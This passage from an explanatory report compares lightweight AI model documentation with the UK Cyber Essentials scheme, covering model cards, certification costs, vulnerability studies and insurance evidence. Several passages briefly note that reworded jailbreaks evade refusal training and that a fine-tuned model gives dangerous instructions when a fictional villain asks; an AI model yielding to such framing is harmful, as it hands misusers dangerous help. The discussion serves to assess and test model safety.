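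A firm that gets "high-risk" can move on from the questionnaire to testing, perhaps after a lawyer has confirmed the result. If the result is wrong, the firm would lose some time and money. A firm that gets "not high-risk" should record the answers that led to it and check them against the Commission's examples, because a mistake here could harm the people the product affects. It should also repeat the questionnaire when the product's purpose or the law changes. Neither firm should type confidential details into a chatbot without knowing who stores them.

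Model cards can also give false reassurance, since the maker writes the card and usually nobody checks it. Chae and colleagues discuss the danger of "safetywashing", in which a company publishes impressive safety information that does little to make its product safer. They also consider the objection that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform anyone. They reply that model cards have more expert readers, but still advise against adding too many fields.

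### The fields that would help the next user most

A short card can be very useful if it contains facts the next person couldn't easily find out. The entries below are for an invented version of the hobbyist's role-play model.

| Field | Example entry | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model and later changes | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the official chat version, then one round of LoRA | Shows whether the model had safety training to begin with |
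| Results beside the starting model's | Complied with 198 of 440 harmful requests; the starting model complied with 152 | Shows what the fine-tuning changed |
| Test conditions | SORRY-Bench with its own judge, in English, no system prompt | Lets someone else repeat the test |
| What nobody has tested | Long conversations, other languages, refusal of harmless requests | Shows where to test first |
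| Known failures | Often gives dangerous instructions if a fictional villain asks for them | Provides a prompt to test and a fault to fix |
| Training data | 12,000 stories, a quarter of them written by another model; real names not removed | Warns of privacy leaks and inherited habits |
| Unsuitable uses | Toys, medical advice, hiring | Warns product makers and, in the EU, can affect who has a provider's duties |
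| Version and contact | Version 1.2, 4 December 2026, with an email address | Lets people report faults in the right version |

Chae and colleagues would put a model's origins first and make benchmark results optional. They argue that nobody can understand a model's safety without knowing which earlier models shaped it. The audit of public fine-tunes supports putting origins first, because the worst result in the Llama group seems to have come from starting with the raw model. But fine-tunes that appeared to share a starting point still differed by up to 12 points on harmful compliance, so a fine-tuner should publish both the model's origins and its benchmark results.

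Someone with no budget can complete most of a model card in under an hour. Even "not tested" is a useful entry, because the next user might otherwise assume that somebody had run the tests. Anyone who fine-tunes the model again can copy the description of its origins and add a line to it. The test results are the only part they have to redo.

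## A minimum standard in cybersecurity: Cyber Essentials

There is little direct evidence on whether simplified AI assessments prevent harm, but cybersecurity has a longer record. In June 2014 the UK launched Cyber Essentials, a minimum standard meant to be affordable for small firms, and there have since been several attempts to find out whether it works.

### Five controls and two certificates

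The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body, owns the scheme. It covers common attacks over the internet, which criminals can carry out with tools that anyone can get. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* page compares such an attack to a thief trying a front door to see if it's unlocked. A firm needs five technical controls:

- **Firewalls** block connections from the internet that the firm doesn't need.
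- **Secure configuration** means changing default passwords and removing unused accounts and features.
- **User access control** gives staff access only to what their jobs require.
- **Malware protection** stops harmful software from running.
- **Security update management** keeps software up to date. The deadline for installing a security fix is 14 days after its release, according to Heaton (2026), in *What Cyber Essentials actually involves*.

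For the basic certificate, a firm fills in an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year.

Forensic Control (2026), which sells certification, listed the basic fee in July as £320 for a firm with fewer than 10 users and £440 for one with 10 to 49. Its Plus fees were £1,350 and £1,600. In November the government introduced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized firms, which cuts the basic fee to between £80 and £125, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). The discount applies only to a firm's first certificate, according to EconoTimes' *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber Essentials* (2026). These prices exclude VAT and the cost of fixing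 any problems the firm finds, such as a computer too old to receive updates.

### How many small firms take part

A newsletter from DCMS (2026), the ministry now responsible for the scheme, gives a record total of 61,430 certificates for the year to June 2026. This total counts the many firms with Plus twice, because they also have the basic certificate. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) counts only the 46,245 basic certificates and compares them with the number of UK businesses with employees.

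| Staff | Basic certificates | Share of businesses | Share with Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 9.6% |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% | 25.8% |

The shares are estimates because one organisation can hold several certificates. They are rising in every size class, but the firms that most need a cheap standard are still the least likely to be certified, even though £320 is a small expense for most businesses.

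Firms obtained about 29% of that year's certificates because a contract, regulator, insurer or grant provider required certification. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that no firm had certified because a customer asked, but CyberSmart says this is probably because the application form no longer offers that answer. A voluntary AI standard would probably reach few three-person startups unless their customers or model suppliers required it.

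### Testing the controls against 200 known vulnerabilities

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examined whether the controls would protect against real vulnerabilities. The UK government sponsored the work, which began at Lancaster University. The team drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 that a public database had listed over the two years before 2015. They then studied a finance company, a specialist scientific business, a web developer and a hotel.

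The researchers reviewed the design and settings of each firm's network and held interviews. They didn't attack the networks, because small firms rarely have a spare system to test on. They worked out which vulnerabilities applied to each firm's equipment and software, and two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would deal with them.

Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm.

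| Result with all five controls in place | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

Of the 40 in the middle row, 38 depended on a supplier that had not yet released a fix. The other two were flaws in hardware or software that nobody could repair. Security updates contributed to more of the successes than any other control. The four firms had similar results, with full mitigation ranging from 62% to 72%.

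DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) uses a higher figure, citing the Lancaster team's 2015 report for the claim that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities. That figure seems to combine full and partial mitigation. But a firm waiting for a supplier's fix is still open to attack, so 69% better describes what it can achieve on its own.

Even the 69% figure depends on firms applying the controls almost perfectly, as Such and colleagues acknowledge. It also weights every vulnerability equally, although criminals exploit some far more than others, so it isn't the share of attacks that the controls would stop. The study left out insiders, targeted attacks and phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Muncaster reports that phishing was among the main causes of incidents in a 2026 survey of 500 small and medium-sized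 UK firms by the security company ESET.

The vulnerabilities are also more than a decade old. Ministers told business leaders that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, but that the weaknesses are often the same as before, such as missing updates and poor passwords (DSIT, 2026). That supports the choice of controls but not necessarily the 14-day deadline for installing updates. A firm that waits two weeks to install a security fix gives an attacker plenty of time to turn that fix into a working attack with a model like GLM 5.3.

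### What the government's evaluation measured

For the impact evaluation, the consultancy Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their own understanding of security, which the evaluators attributed partly to overconfidence.

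The evaluators didn't try to measure how many attacks the scheme had prevented, because attacks can be infrequent and firms may not admit to them. They also couldn't check in detail how similar the two groups were. The survey is therefore good evidence of what certified firms think of the scheme, but weak evidence of whether it protects them.

Users also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the certificate. In a separate 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas, far more than had certified. So even if the controls work very well, the certificate may add much less, because some firms already had the controls before they certified.

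One result suggests that a short list is useful, because firms with extensive security procedures can still neglect the basics. Of 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls, even though ISO 27001 is a much more elaborate security standard.

### Why certified firms make fewer insurance claims

The most impressive evidence comes from insurance. The evaluation quotes an NCSC figure, based on claims from 2022, that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. In *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) put the difference at 92% but didn't say how many firms or claims this was based on. He also said the government holds no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the past year. Tech Monitor has criticised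 the NCSC for citing such figures without sources.

Certified firms claim less on their insurance in this comparison, but the certificate may not be the reason. Careful firms are more likely to get certified and would probably have fewer incidents anyway (a selection effect).

Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect. If 900 of 1,000 certified firms are careful, the group makes 9 + 5 = 14 claims. If only 300 of 1,000 uncertified firms are careful, that group makes 3 + 35 = 38. The certified firms make 63% fewer claims only because more of them are careful.

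In this example, selection alone could produce a gap of at most 80%, and only if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified one careless. For it to produce a gap of 92%, careless firms would have to claim more than twelve times as often as careful ones. This makes it more likely that the controls do some good, but how much is still unknown. Selection can also work in the other direction if firms certify because they hold valuable data and expect attacks. Certified firms in the evaluation were more worried about an attack than the others, scoring 5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7.

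The NCSC describes a case where careful firms were less able to select themselves. One of the UK's largest wealth managers, which Tech Monitor identifies as St James's Place, asked its entire network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and then saw about 80% fewer security incidents. But the NCSC mentions no comparison group in its summary, so other changes at the same time could explain part of the fall.

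A lottery would show more clearly whether certification reduces claims. The government has set aside up to £7 million to pay for first certificates and support for small suppliers that large companies nominate. If it chose the recipients at random, they would differ from the suppliers who missed out only by chance and by the offer, and it could compare the two groups' claims. If 3% of uncertified firms claim each year and certification halves that, about 1,500 firms in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the full price of £440, those certificates would cost £660,000.

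The Plus certificate is not a guarantee either. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis from the University of Strathclyde, concludes that neither level is adequate as independent assurance, and notes that attackers have breached prominent organisations that held a certificate at the time. The research focused on large organisations, whose networks are harder to cover with a short checklist, so the criticism applies less to a firm with ten laptops.

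### Which AI faults resemble an unlocked door

Cyber Essentials can be short because thousands of firms use the same software with the same security flaws. Usually someone has already found the flaw and written a fix, so an assessor only needs to ask whether the firm has installed it. Some faults in AI products are similar.

| Fault | Fix | How an outsider could check | What could still go wrong |
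|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the model supplier's API is visible in the app's code | Cancel it and keep a new one on the firm's server | Search the code | Someone breaks into the server |
| No content filter | Screen questions and answers | Send a few plainly unsuitable requests | The filter misses subtler ones |
| No age check on a chatbot for adults | Add one | Try to sign up as a child | Children lie or borrow an account |
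| Users can switch to a model the firm never tested | Remove the setting | Look for it | The tested model has faults too |
| No way to report a fault | Publish an address and name someone to read the messages | Send a test report | People suffer harm before anyone reports it |

The exposed key is the closest match, because it is an ordinary security fault. Anyone who copied the pharmacy startup's key could send requests at the startup's expense, and the supplier might suspend the startup's account over the content of those requests. The startup can check whether the key is in its code, and cancelling the key makes any copy useless.

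A filter is harder to assess, because a firm can truthfully say it has one even if the filter barely works. Cyber Essentials has the same problem with malware protection, since that also misses some threats. For a product like the Kumma bear, asking whether a filter exists would take a minute, but finding out whether it stops sexual conversations would require the long tests described earlier.

Unlike the other fixes, the reporting address also helps with faults nobody predicted. A parent who hears a toy say something alarming can report it without knowing the cause. The address would help the hobbyist much less, since the hobbyist can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

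Published jailbreaks are only partly comparable to known software vulnerabilities. A tool like garak can try a list of known attacks on any model, much as a scanner checks software for known vulnerabilities. But a software update usually fixes a vulnerability for every attacker, whereas a model trained to refuse one jailbreak may still comply with a reworded version. This makes it easier for the industry to standardise testing for jailbreaks than fixing them.

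Installing security updates quickly, the most successful control in the Lancaster study, also transfers badly to AI. It is nearly always good advice for ordinary software, but a new version of a language model can change every answer a product gives. A firm that installed one within 14 days without testing it might remove one fault and introduce another. An AI standard would have to require a test before each update, which takes far more work than installing it.

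### Faults without a known fix

Fine-tuning can create a fault that no public database lists, because the fault didn't exist until the firm trained its model. Fine-tuning on the same harmless data made one small model much more willing to help with harmful requests and another less willing. A fine-tuner can use a checklist to confirm that they tested the finished model, but not to predict the results or which repair will work. To find out, an assessor would have to run the model with prompts that suit the product, much as Cyber Essentials Plus assessors test a firm's systems directly.

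Rare, severe misuse is even less like the opportunistic attacks that Cyber Essentials is meant to stop. The scheme isn't designed for a skilled attacker who has chosen a particular victim, and the NCSC advises organisations facing that threat to do more. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon may be just as persistent, and there is no standard fix that a small publisher could apply to downloadable weights and an assessor could check.

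Such misuse could also make a minimum standard look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 small firms with chatbots together have 100 common incidents a year, each causing £2,000 of harm, and one disaster every ten years that causes £10 million. On average, the common incidents cause £200,000 of harm a year and the disasters cause £1 million. A standard that prevents 90 of the common incidents but no disasters reduces the number of incidents by 90% but the total harm by only 15%. An insurer that counted claims over two or three years without a disaster would probably see only the 90% drop in incidents.
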